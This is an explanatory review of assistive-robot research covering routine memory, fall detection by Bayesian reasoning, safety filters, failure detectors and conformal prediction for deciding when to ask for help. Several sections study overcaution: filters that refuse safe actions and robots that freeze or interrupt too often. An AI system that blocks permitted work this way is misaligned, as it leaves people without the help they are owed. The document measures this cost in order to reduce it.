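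*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that stores its memory of one person's morning routine as text. The text lists the phases of the morning, the cues in each phase and the help that each cue calls for. About once a second, a vision-language model reads the text along with recent camera images and either picks a task, such as bringing the milk, or does nothing. A version of π0.5 carries out the task. Each evening, the vision-language model reviews the day's video and revises the text.

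Over five days, the delay before the model picked the right task fell from about five seconds to one. The robot completed 41 of 60 tasks, compared with 23 for a π0.5 model that had to choose the tasks as well as carry them out. The main test covered one person's breakfast routine, in recordings of about four minutes a day.

### The resident on the floor

Now suppose a robot finds a resident sitting on the kitchen floor at breakfast time. Say that the resident falls on one morning in a thousand, so the prior is 0.001. The chance of seeing them on the floor is 0.9 after a fall and 0.002 on a normal morning, when they might be looking for something in a low cupboard. Then

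$$P(\text{fall} \mid \text{floor}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.002 \times 0.999} \approx 0.31$$

One observation has raised the probability of a fall from 0.1% to 31%. But a normal morning is still more likely, so a robot that acts on the most probable explanation will carry on with breakfast.

The right response also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed fall counts as 100 units of harm, a needless ambulance as 10, and asking a question as 0.5. Suppose also that, when asked, someone who has fallen asks for help 60% of the time, doesn't answer 35% of the time, and says "I'm fine" 5% of the time. For someone who hasn't fallen, the figures are 1%, 4% and 95%.

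| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on with breakfast | 31.1 |
| Call an ambulance at once | 6.9 |
| Ask, and call unless the answer is "I'm fine" | 2.4 |

Asking is best because the answer greatly changes the probability of a fall, which drops to about 2% if the resident says "I'm fine" and rises to 80% if there is no reply. If the resident says they are fine, the robot can check again a few minutes later. Calling an ambulance at once would be better than asking only if the penalty for a needless call were less than about 3 on this scale. Trying to lift the resident without asking could make an injury worse.

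All this assumes that a fall is among the explanations the robot considers. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. GAP draws its list of goals from the household's past activity, so the list would not include a first fall. The 2022 model tracks only objects, and a fall may not move any. Patel and Chernova consider it an advantage of that model that the robot later puts away the breakfast things it set out if someone skips breakfast, but it would do the same if the person had missed breakfast because of a fall.

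### Weakest on the day the routine breaks

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a person switches from a morning routine that involves cereal to one that includes vitamins. On the first day, the system that remembered the old routine detected fewer chances to help than a model with no memory. After one evening's revision, it did about as well as a system that had learned only the new routine.

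That is quick enough for vitamins, but the robot can't wait another day to learn how to respond to a fall. Learning a routine can also make it miss a fall. If the resident stretches on the kitchen floor every other morning, the chance of seeing them there on a normal day is 0.5 instead of 0.002, and the probability that they have fallen when the robot sees them there drops to 0.2%. The robot has correctly learned that sitting on the floor is normal in this home, but it will now disregard the same sight after a real fall unless it detects another sign.

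*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) tested a simpler predictor, GLOBE, in homes where people, pets and toddlers also moved things around. GLOBE counts how often activities and objects follow one another, and uses a language model to choose the next object only when the counts give less than 50% confidence. GLOBE trained in eight seconds, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours, and the two scored almost the same in undisturbed homes.

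With no disturbances, GLOBE's score for predicting objects fell only slightly, from 0.60 for the more consistent habits to 0.57 for the less consistent ones. When a simulated toddler also moved things, it fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Irregular habits and a toddler together hurt GLOBE's predictions more than either alone, even though its training data included toddlers.

### Can a robot prepare for the exception?

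Developers can take the prior probabilities of dangerous events from data beyond a single home. A robot can learn very little from sixty days without a fall, since that record is consistent with a fall rate as high as about 5% a day. Estimating a probability as low as 0.001 requires records of many people.

It is better to keep the prior accurate, however harmful a fall is. The figure for a missed fall already includes that harm, so raising the prior would count it twice. If the developer raises the prior to 0.01, the robot will put the probability of a fall at 82% when it sees the resident on the floor, and by the figures above it should call an ambulance without asking. In 69% of these cases nobody will have fallen. The developer can instead account for the harm by having the robot ask at a lower probability. If asking counts as a harm of 0.5 and could prevent a harm of 100, it is worth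 asking once the probability of a fall reaches about 0.5%.

A vision-language model could use its general knowledge to add a fall to the list even in a home where nobody has fallen, but only if the design allows it. In GLOBE, the language model can choose only from a few objects already selected using the counts. Even with more options, a model may not act on its knowledge, as the household-hazard tests showed.

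Asking questions early helps robots handle ordinary variation. In a demonstration by Patel and colleagues, a robot had learned that someone usually has an apple for breakfast, and it failed to help on a day when they wanted cereal. When it asked beforehand, it was able to help. In a simulation where the answers were always correct, asking questions raised SLaTe-PRO's score on irregular activities from 0.43 to 0.49.

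SLaTe-PRO asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, regardless of potential harm. An even chance between cereal and oatmeal has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while a 31% chance of a fall has only 0.89 bits, so a robot that followed this rule and could ask only one question would ask about the cereal. The question also has to let the user give the right answer. Patel and colleagues report that when a user said no to cereal, the system sometimes predicted oatmeal, because it treated breakfast as certain.

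### The price of unwanted help

Each question takes little effort to answer, but a robot might watch for hundreds of signs of danger. If it watches for 300, and each appears by chance on one normal day in 500, it will ask about four needless questions a week. Residents may then start saying "I'm fine" without listening, which makes the answer less informative.

Anticipating people's needs also reduces their privacy. SLaTe-PRO learned from 60 days of a household's activity, and Lee and colleagues' system reviews video of the person every evening. The record that lets a robot notice a missed breakfast also shows when someone gets up, what they eat and who visits. An older person might accept a detector that only recognizes falls but refuse a camera system that learns their daily routine.

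Many older people want to stay independent, as Stefanakos (2026) points out in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, an account of care-robot research at the University of York. Someone recovering from a stroke may want to fetch their own cereal because the walk to the cupboard is good practice. A score that counts every saved move as a benefit will favor a robot that fetches it for them. Patel and Chernova's definition of an action's cost to a person includes enjoyment and preference, but their 2026 simulation gives every ordinary move the same cost.

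Watching what people correct may be less intrusive than asking them what they prefer. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues for learning preferences from what people do during a task, since questionnaires are a burden and preferences can change as the work goes on. If someone moves a dish the robot has just put away, the robot learns where similar dishes go. This method suits putting away dishes, where a first mistake does little harm, but not handling medication.

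### Predicting where a person will walk

Robots that move around a home also have to predict where people will go. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022) previewed a planner for this in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, and the York team has since tested it on a real robot. The planner represents the home as a network of places joined by paths. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability $p_i$ that the robot will get along it successfully. The safest route is the one with the highest

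$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i p_i$$

A short route with two stretches, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 81% of the time, while a longer route with four stretches at 99% each succeeds 96% of the time. If the planner predicts that a person will walk through the kitchen, it raises its risk estimate for the paths there, which can make a detour the better choice.

The York researchers varied how predictable the person was, in simulation and with a wheeled TIAGo robot in a home-like setting. As the person became less predictable, the planner chose safer routes, even when they were longer. If no route was safe enough, the robot could ask the person to move aside, or wait and plan again. Stefanakos gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much the predictions helped.

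The design handles wrong predictions well. It uses predictions mainly to avoid delays, and separate sensors prevent collisions when someone moves unexpectedly, so a surprise slows the robot but shouldn't cause an injury. But predicting movement can't replace understanding what is happening. A robot could correctly predict that a resident lying on the kitchen floor will stay still, then drive around them without recognizing that they may need help.

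### Foreseeing a spill

Household robots face many hazards besides collisions, such as spills. Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University builds safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take and replace it if it's dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles.

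By the time sweets are visibly falling it is too late, so the filter has to recognize the moment when a spill becomes unavoidable. The group built it in these steps:

1. Record the arm handling the bag 1,300 times. In 1,000 of the recordings it moved at random, in 150 it picked the bag up safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets.
2. Train a *world model*, a network that compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how $z$ will change after each action.
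3. Train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when a spill is visible.
4. Use the world model's predictions to compute a safety value $V(z)$ for each situation.

For a world model without randomness, the safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted situation after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best from now on, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter predicts one step ahead, and if the value would fall below a small safety margin, a backup policy takes over.

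In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% without leaving any task unfinished. With the real bag, it cut spills by 63.6% for a policy that had learned a bad grip. Sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the filtered runs, but usually only a few.

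A world model can also be wrong about situations it never learned from. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives into a danger zone missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to somewhere safe, so the safety filter lets it continue.

To fix this, they trained several networks to make the same prediction and treated strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. They then ran 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack.

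| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure also counts ordinary randomness as unfamiliar. It prevented slightly more failures, but the robot finished fewer tasks than it did with no filter.

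These filters assume that the robot starts somewhere familiar and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. They can steer a robot away from actions with unfamiliar results, which improves on a policy that is confident everywhere, but they can't prevent outside disturbances, such as a toddler walking into the room. *When World Models Lie* (2026) begins to address such surprises with a filter that becomes more cautious when its world model's recent predictions have been wrong.

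### Refusing safe actions too

A filter can only distinguish situations that its world model represents differently. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure what this costs. They sort recorded actions into groups that look alike to the filter. If group $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the *overlap* is

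$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

or the share of safe actions that are in a group with at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it is to stop every dangerous one.

Suppose a world model represents the pill bottle and the coffee table but not whether a toddler lives in the home. Leaving the bottle on the table then looks the same in every home, so the filter must either allow it everywhere or block it everywhere. A representation that includes the toddler would let the filter tell these homes apart, which a more cautious threshold can't do. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found the least overlap between safe and dangerous cases when a separate network learned only from examples labelled safe or dangerous. The filter built on that network blocked the fewest safe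 actions.

The central hypothesis of Bajcsy's group is that nuanced safety behavior requires an equally nuanced representation of the world, according to *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering* (Kohlhaas, 2026). *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user give a filter an image of what to avoid, which could help when the right action differs between homes.

### The robot that can't move

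In *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case of caution, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might go and rules out every path that someone might cross. A person who walks at 1.3 metres a second and could turn either way might be anywhere within 2.6 metres after two seconds, which is enough to block most corridors. In a crowd of 20, if each person has a 10% chance of crossing a given path, the chance that it stays clear is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If every path is like this, the robot has no permitted move and stands still.

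As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains, a robot can freeze even if it has everyone's exact path, unless it also models how people and robots cooperate. People in a crowd make room for one another, so the gap a robot needs may not exist until the robot starts to move and someone steps aside. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles will never find that gap.

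The robot in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where it would get stuck or be in people's way, and steers around that area. The paper reports more than 80% less freezing in challenging scenes. A third solution, probably the easiest in a home, is to ask someone to move to one side, as the York robot does.

A robot can freeze even without a crowd around it. In the test with three blocks by Nakamura and colleagues, a rival filter with a stricter risk limit reduced failures only from 28% to 22% but raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 70%. A household robot holding a pill bottle could freeze in the same way. If it puts the bottle on the coffee table, a toddler might reach it. If it uses a high shelf, a resident with stiff joints might fall while reaching for the bottle, and if it keeps holding the bottle, it might drop it. If the robot rules out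 every action that could cause harm, it has no options left. It has to compare how likely and how bad each outcome is, including the harm from doing nothing, and handing the bottle to an adult is then usually the best choice.

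## Flagging uncertainty: how a machine can tell that it may be wrong

Handing the pill bottle to an adult is a good choice, but a robot will do so only if its software detects that the usual place might be wrong. Researchers have built several kinds of warning signal for this, which are fairly good at detecting when a robot is bungling its task but much worse at detecting when it is smoothly doing the wrong thing.

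### An unclear request or an unfamiliar scene

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a person telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The request is ambiguous even if the robot recognizes both bowls perfectly. More training wouldn't show it which bowl the person meant, but the person can tell it with one word.

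The robot might instead find a single bowl on the counter, a ceramic one with a thin metal rim, unlike anything in its training. The request is clear, but the robot's training hasn't covered the situation. Better data or a closer look would help, but asking "which bowl?" would not.

When an instruction is ambiguous, a model tends to spread its ratings over several options, perhaps 50% for each bowl. But it often still rates one option highly when it lacks relevant knowledge, because a network can be highly confident about inputs very different from its training data. A robot that checks only whether its ratings are spread out may therefore ask which of the two bowls to heat and then heat the one with the metal rim.

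Chance also creates uncertainty. A robot pouring coffee beans may spill a few even in a familiar kitchen. Statisticians call this uncertainty *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. A detector that doesn't distinguish the two will stop the robot needlessly, as the cruder safety filter did in the block-pulling trials by Seo and colleagues.

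### Confidence, disagreement, distance and internal state

The signal that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. Many models produce their output in small pieces called tokens and give each token a probability, so a run of low probabilities may be a sign of error. Another signal is disagreement, which developers can measure by drawing several actions from the same policy, or by training several networks, and comparing the answers. They can also measure how far the network's internal representation of the current scene lies from stored examples, or train a small second network to predict failure from the policy's internal state.

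*SAFE* (2025) compared these signals in simulation, on tasks absent from the detectors' training data. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 53.8% | 69.4% | – | – |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% |
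| Distance from stored runs | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| SAFE, trained on internal state | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% |

Token confidence was little better than chance for OpenVLA, and it isn't available for π0, which doesn't produce tokens. Disagreement among sampled actions was more informative, but sampling ten actions made π0 take 1.5 times as long to respond and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. SAFE did best on average, but distance worked better for π0-FAST and disagreement worked better for π0, so a developer can't assume that one signal will suit every robot.

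A high AUROC shows that a score ranks runs well, but not that the score can be read as a probability. It can be read that way if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that when it reports 80% confidence in a hundred cases, it is right in about 80 of them.

Developers can instruct a language model to express uncertainty in words. Ren and colleagues had a model list the options that could still be right, and this did worst of the methods they compared. Having the model answer only "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success rates, but users could not choose the rate. The model was Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, and current models may well be better at this.

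### Watching a policy at work

SAFE warns of failure using the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model. Its developers found that in failing runs from different tasks, these numbers ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the model's state entered the zone when the robot dropped a pot. A network of only one or two layers turns the numbers into a warning score in less than a millisecond.

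Developers need recordings of failures to train SAFE. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs alone. One version uses two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. Because the second network trains only on those runs, a large mismatch suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. This takes far less computation than running several complete networks and comparing their outputs. Xu and colleagues left that method out for this reason, and because earlier work had found the two-network version more accurate.

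FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures use whichever version of FAIL-Detect did best in each setting, so a developer who has to pick one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Both systems use successful runs to set their alarm thresholds, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, will ever set off the alarm. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector can meet it even if it never catches some kinds of failure.

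The guarantee also holds only while conditions stay the same. In simulation, the thresholds still worked after Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres mid-run. But on real robots, they gave a policy trained on white and grey towels a green one, or a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

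### How much warning?

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, took a simpler approach with π0.5. They trained a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to estimate how much of the task is left, written $\hat\zeta$, which runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The warning score compares this with the usual schedule:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

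where $t$ is the time so far and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If a job usually takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should be left after 15. If the estimate is that 60% is left, the score is 0.35, and the alarm goes off if that exceeds the threshold.

They tested the probe and its rivals on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. With each threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the detectors had caught these shares of the failed runs by each point:

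| Detector | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | The end | Average point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, no memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, retrained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video. It takes about half a second per judgement, while the probe takes a few hundredths of a millisecond.

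Even the best detector missed 23% of the failures, and none caught many early. In a 20-second job, the average first alarm would come between 11 and 15 seconds in. That is soon enough to stop a robot that keeps pushing at a jammed drawer, but perhaps too late to keep it from dropping a glass. In the examples from SAFE's tests on a real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper.

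Part of the timing problem comes from the labels. SAFE's training labels mark a failed run as failed from the start, even if the robot did well for most of it. *FailureSpot* (2026) shows that this can make alarms too early or too late, and improves the alarms by marking when each failure began. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) raises alarms close to that moment without the extra labels, and its balanced accuracy is up to 11.7% better than the strongest rival classifier's. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It combines a measure of how far the current state is from familiar ones with a check on whether each new chunk of planned actions agrees with the previous one.

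Results on real robots are less consistent. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks 20 times each. Their probe was good at telling good moments from bad ones when the robot stacked blocks, with an AUROC of 0.87. When the robot poured coffee beans, the AUROC was 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suspect that spills happen partly by chance and take up too little of the image to affect the model's internal state. But when they left pouring out of the probe's training, its score on pouring rose to 0.84, so 20 runs may be too few to tell how well the probe works on that task.

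*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) put SAFE through a tougher test, on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, changed lighting and reworded instructions. With π0, SAFE's average F1 score was 0.41, while a rule that calls every run a failure scored 0.73. F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged, which favours that rule when most runs fail, as about 58% did here. The rule would be no use as an alarm, but SAFE's low score still shows that it did badly in these conditions.

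Rajaprakash and colleagues then added deliberately altered runs to SAFE's training and calibration. The score rose to 0.54 with π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. This approach takes extra robot time, and the improvement may not carry over to kinds of change that the added runs lack. It also doesn't restore the formal limit on false alarms.

All these tests define failure as not completing the task properly. A robot that smoothly sets the pill bottle down beside a toddler is carrying out its task as expected, and its internal state probably looks like that of any successful run. To catch that mistake, a detector would have to learn from runs that people had labelled as harmful or harmless.

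### Three descriptions of one window

A robot that works in a building for months needs a memory of what is where, and many systems use a vision-language model to write the description they store for each object. If the image shows the object from a bad angle, the description may be wrong, and nothing in the memory marks it as doubtful.

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, address this with UQ-DAAAM, a system from MIT. It works in these steps:

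1. Choose three views of each object and have the vision-language model describe each one separately.
2. Turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Compute an uncertainty score from how much the lists differ and how unsure the model was of its own words.
4. For objects with high scores, take up to two more views, choosing those that show the object large and near the centre.
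5. Merge the descriptions, giving preference to the later views and keeping any unresolved alternatives, such as "white or gray".

The score is

$$u = \log\det\left(Z^\top Z + \lambda I\right)$$

where each column of $Z$ holds one description's numbers and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant. The determinant measures the squared volume that the columns span. For two descriptions of equal weight with similarity $c$, it is $1 - c^2$, or about 0.1 for near-identical descriptions ($c = 0.95$) and 1 for unrelated ones ($c = 0$). Low token probabilities lengthen a column and so raise the score.

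The first three descriptions of one object identified it as an air vent, a market signboard and a slatted structure. Closer views showed that it was a window with a dark frame, and its normalized uncertainty score fell from 0.85 to 0.31. Over a set of long outdoor recordings, UQ-DAAAM raised the accuracy of answers about the scene from 71.1% to 76.1%. Accuracy rose to only 71.6% when the extra views went to randomly chosen objects, and to 73.8% when they went to the objects with the poorest views. The uncertainty score therefore accounts for at most about half of the gain.

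Another object was a bicycle rack, which the model first described as a mailbox, a trash can and a box. With better views, the model called it a phone booth, and the uncertainty score fell even though the answer was still wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions from several views can agree on the same mistake. One model wrote all the descriptions, so its errors are not independent. Measuring disagreement among networks trained on the same data has the same weakness.

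In Andrew Corselli's article *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* (Tech Briefs, 2026; summarized by MIT News), Gorlo says that robot perception is moving towards prediction, much as people work. People are surprised, for example, when what they observe doesn't match what they predicted. UQ-DAAAM compares descriptions only with one another. A robot that first predicted what it would see from the next angle would be more likely to detect a mismatch when it saw the rack.

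### A robot that asks which bowl

KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues built, turns uncertainty into a decision to ask:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the person's instruction, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software has the model choose among the five and records the probability it gives to each letter.
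3. The software drops every option with a probability below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Developers collect $N$ example situations and label the right option in each. They give each example a score of 1 minus the model's rating of the right option, so a high score means that the model rated the right answer poorly. If they will accept an error rate of $\varepsilon$, they put the scores in order and take the one in position

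$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 examples and a 10% error allowance, $k$ is 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the robot keeps every option with a rating of at least 0.18. When the model rates the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and another action 0.10, two options remain, so the robot asks for help. If the ratings were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl would remain, and the robot would go ahead with it.

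The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same mix as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than 0.82, in which case the right option stays on the list.

This argument holds even if the model's ratings are poor. A poor model leads to a lower threshold, so more options stay on the list and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. It still met an 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

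The 90% is also an average over possible sets of examples. With 99 examples, the true rate for a given set is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a threshold strict enough to give a 99% chance of meeting the target. For a target of 85%, that means aiming for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took them an hour and a half, or four hours for jobs with several steps.

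They tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler method, which adds options in order of rating until the ratings reach a chosen total.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office kitchen, target 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
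| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |

KnowNo hit its targets and asked for help less often than the simpler method. It still asked in most trials, partly because Ren and colleagues had filled the tests with ambiguous requests. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the robot's ability to carry it out, which is why the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text description includes everything that matters, since a toddler missing from the description can't affect the language model's ratings.

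Sorting food takes several steps, and a robot that meets its target at each step can still miss it for the whole job. For such jobs, Ren and colleagues extend the method to score each sequence of steps by its worst step, so the target applies to the whole job.

KnowNo works much better when an instruction is ambiguous than when the model lacks relevant knowledge. For the ceramic bowl with the metal rim, the model might rate "put the bowl in the microwave" at 0.95. That would leave only one option, so the robot would start the microwave without asking for help. This would count as one of the errors the developers had agreed to accept.

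### Ninety percent of which situations?

Those accepted errors need not be spread evenly. Say that 98% of situations are common and 2% are rare, and that the right option stays on the list in 91.8% of the common ones and in none of the rare ones. The overall rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.918 + 0.02 \times 0 \approx 0.90$$

The robot meets its 90% guarantee overall, but the guarantee provides no assurance in any rare situation. More examples of the same mix would make the 90% figure more precise without changing how the errors are distributed across situations. If a kind of situation makes up one case in 10,000, a set of 400 examples has only a 4% chance of including one.

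One answer is to calibrate separately for each group, such as homes with toddlers and homes without. The guarantee then holds within each group. But $k$ can't be larger than the number of examples $n$, so each group needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

of them. That is 9 for a 10% error allowance and 99 for a 1% allowance. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option and always ask. Finding 99 examples of a group that makes up 2% of situations takes about 5,000 situations, and for a group that makes up one in 10,000 it takes about a million. Developers can stage some of these examples instead, but only for groups they have thought of, and the robot must be able to recognize which group it is in.

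If a new home merely has a different mix of familiar situations, developers can give each calibration example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new home}}(x)}{P_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

Someone has to estimate both probabilities, and if a few examples carry most of the weight, there is little effective data, as with reweighted training. Weighting can't help with a situation that is missing from the examples, because there is nothing to weight.

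A threshold can become miscalibrated even when nothing has obviously changed. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to mark the most uncertain fifth of objects in their calibration data, but it marked 34.6% of the objects in the test recordings. Xu and colleagues had better results on real robots when they recalibrated in each new setting, but the alarm isn't much use in a new setting until the robot has completed several successful runs there.

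The threshold can also adjust itself while the robot works. Zhao, in *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help*, describes methods that build on work by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès from 2021. In its basic form, the method changes the working error allowance $\varepsilon_t$ after each decision:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the robot's set of options missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and $\gamma$ at 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 4.5 percentage points and makes the robot more cautious. Each correct answer raises it by 0.5 points. Nine correct answers cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10% however much conditions change.

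ACQR, one of Zhao's methods, needs a person to supply the right action at every step, while IQT needs only occasional feedback. ConformalDAgger uses IQT to decide when to request more demonstrations. When the expert began doing the task differently, ConformalDAgger adapted quickly because it requested more demonstrations than an older method that relies on disagreement among networks.

The drawbacks are that people have to keep supplying correct answers while the robot works, and that the robot becomes more cautious only after it has made mistakes. This is fine when the robot is learning where someone keeps the mugs. But when a danger comes up once in five years, the first miss may cause the harm, and a single bad miss hardly changes the long-run error rate.

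### One right flag in 106

A detector aimed directly at uncommon situations has to contend with their rarity. If one decision in 10,000 involves an uncommon situation, and a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary decisions, a million decisions turn out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

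Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 1 in 106. A robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

When failures are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Laboratory tests hide this problem because researchers include so many failures. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, half the runs failed. If a detector catches 64% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs, 93% of its flags are correct at that failure rate. If only one run in 1,000 failed, as one would hope in a product, about one in 79 of its flags would be correct.

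For half the flags to be right in the example above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and a threshold that strict would usually catch fewer of the real cases. An easier improvement is to have a slower model check each flag. If that model is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it passes on about 90 of the 95 real cases and only 100 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining flags are right. In practice, the errors will overlap, because the same odd shadow can mislead both models.

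### When is a question worth asking?

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on, as with the resident on the kitchen floor. In general, let $p$ be the probability that the planned action is a harmful mistake, $H$ the harm it would do, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. If the answer would prevent the mistake, the robot should ask when

$$p\,H > c$$

If a flag is right once in 106 times, the robot should respond to it by asking a question when the possible harm is more than 106 times as bad as the interruption. Poisoning a toddler is far more than 106 times as bad, but putting a cup in the wrong cupboard is not. Without a flag, the probability of an uncommon situation is about 1 in 200,000, so the robot should usually carry on even when the possible harm is serious.

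Unlike this rule, KnowNo's ignores the size of the harm. In the following examples, asking counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the ratings are accurate probabilities.

| | Ratings | Harm of a wrong choice | Expected harm of acting | KnowNo (threshold 0.18) | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which soda to bring | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | Asks | Brings the first |
| Which bowl to heat | 0.85 and 0.15 | 200 | 30 | Heats the first | Asks |

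KnowNo asks the person about a drink but accepts a 15% chance of heating metal without asking. Developers could keep the conformal threshold and add the harm rule, so that the robot also asks when an option it has dropped indicates a serious danger.

The burden of an interruption, $c$, isn't fixed either, since people stop listening when a robot asks too often. A robot that raises a hundred flags a day should rank them by expected harm and ask only about the few at the top. If the person can't give a useful answer, asking doesn't help, and the robot needs another way to handle the situation.

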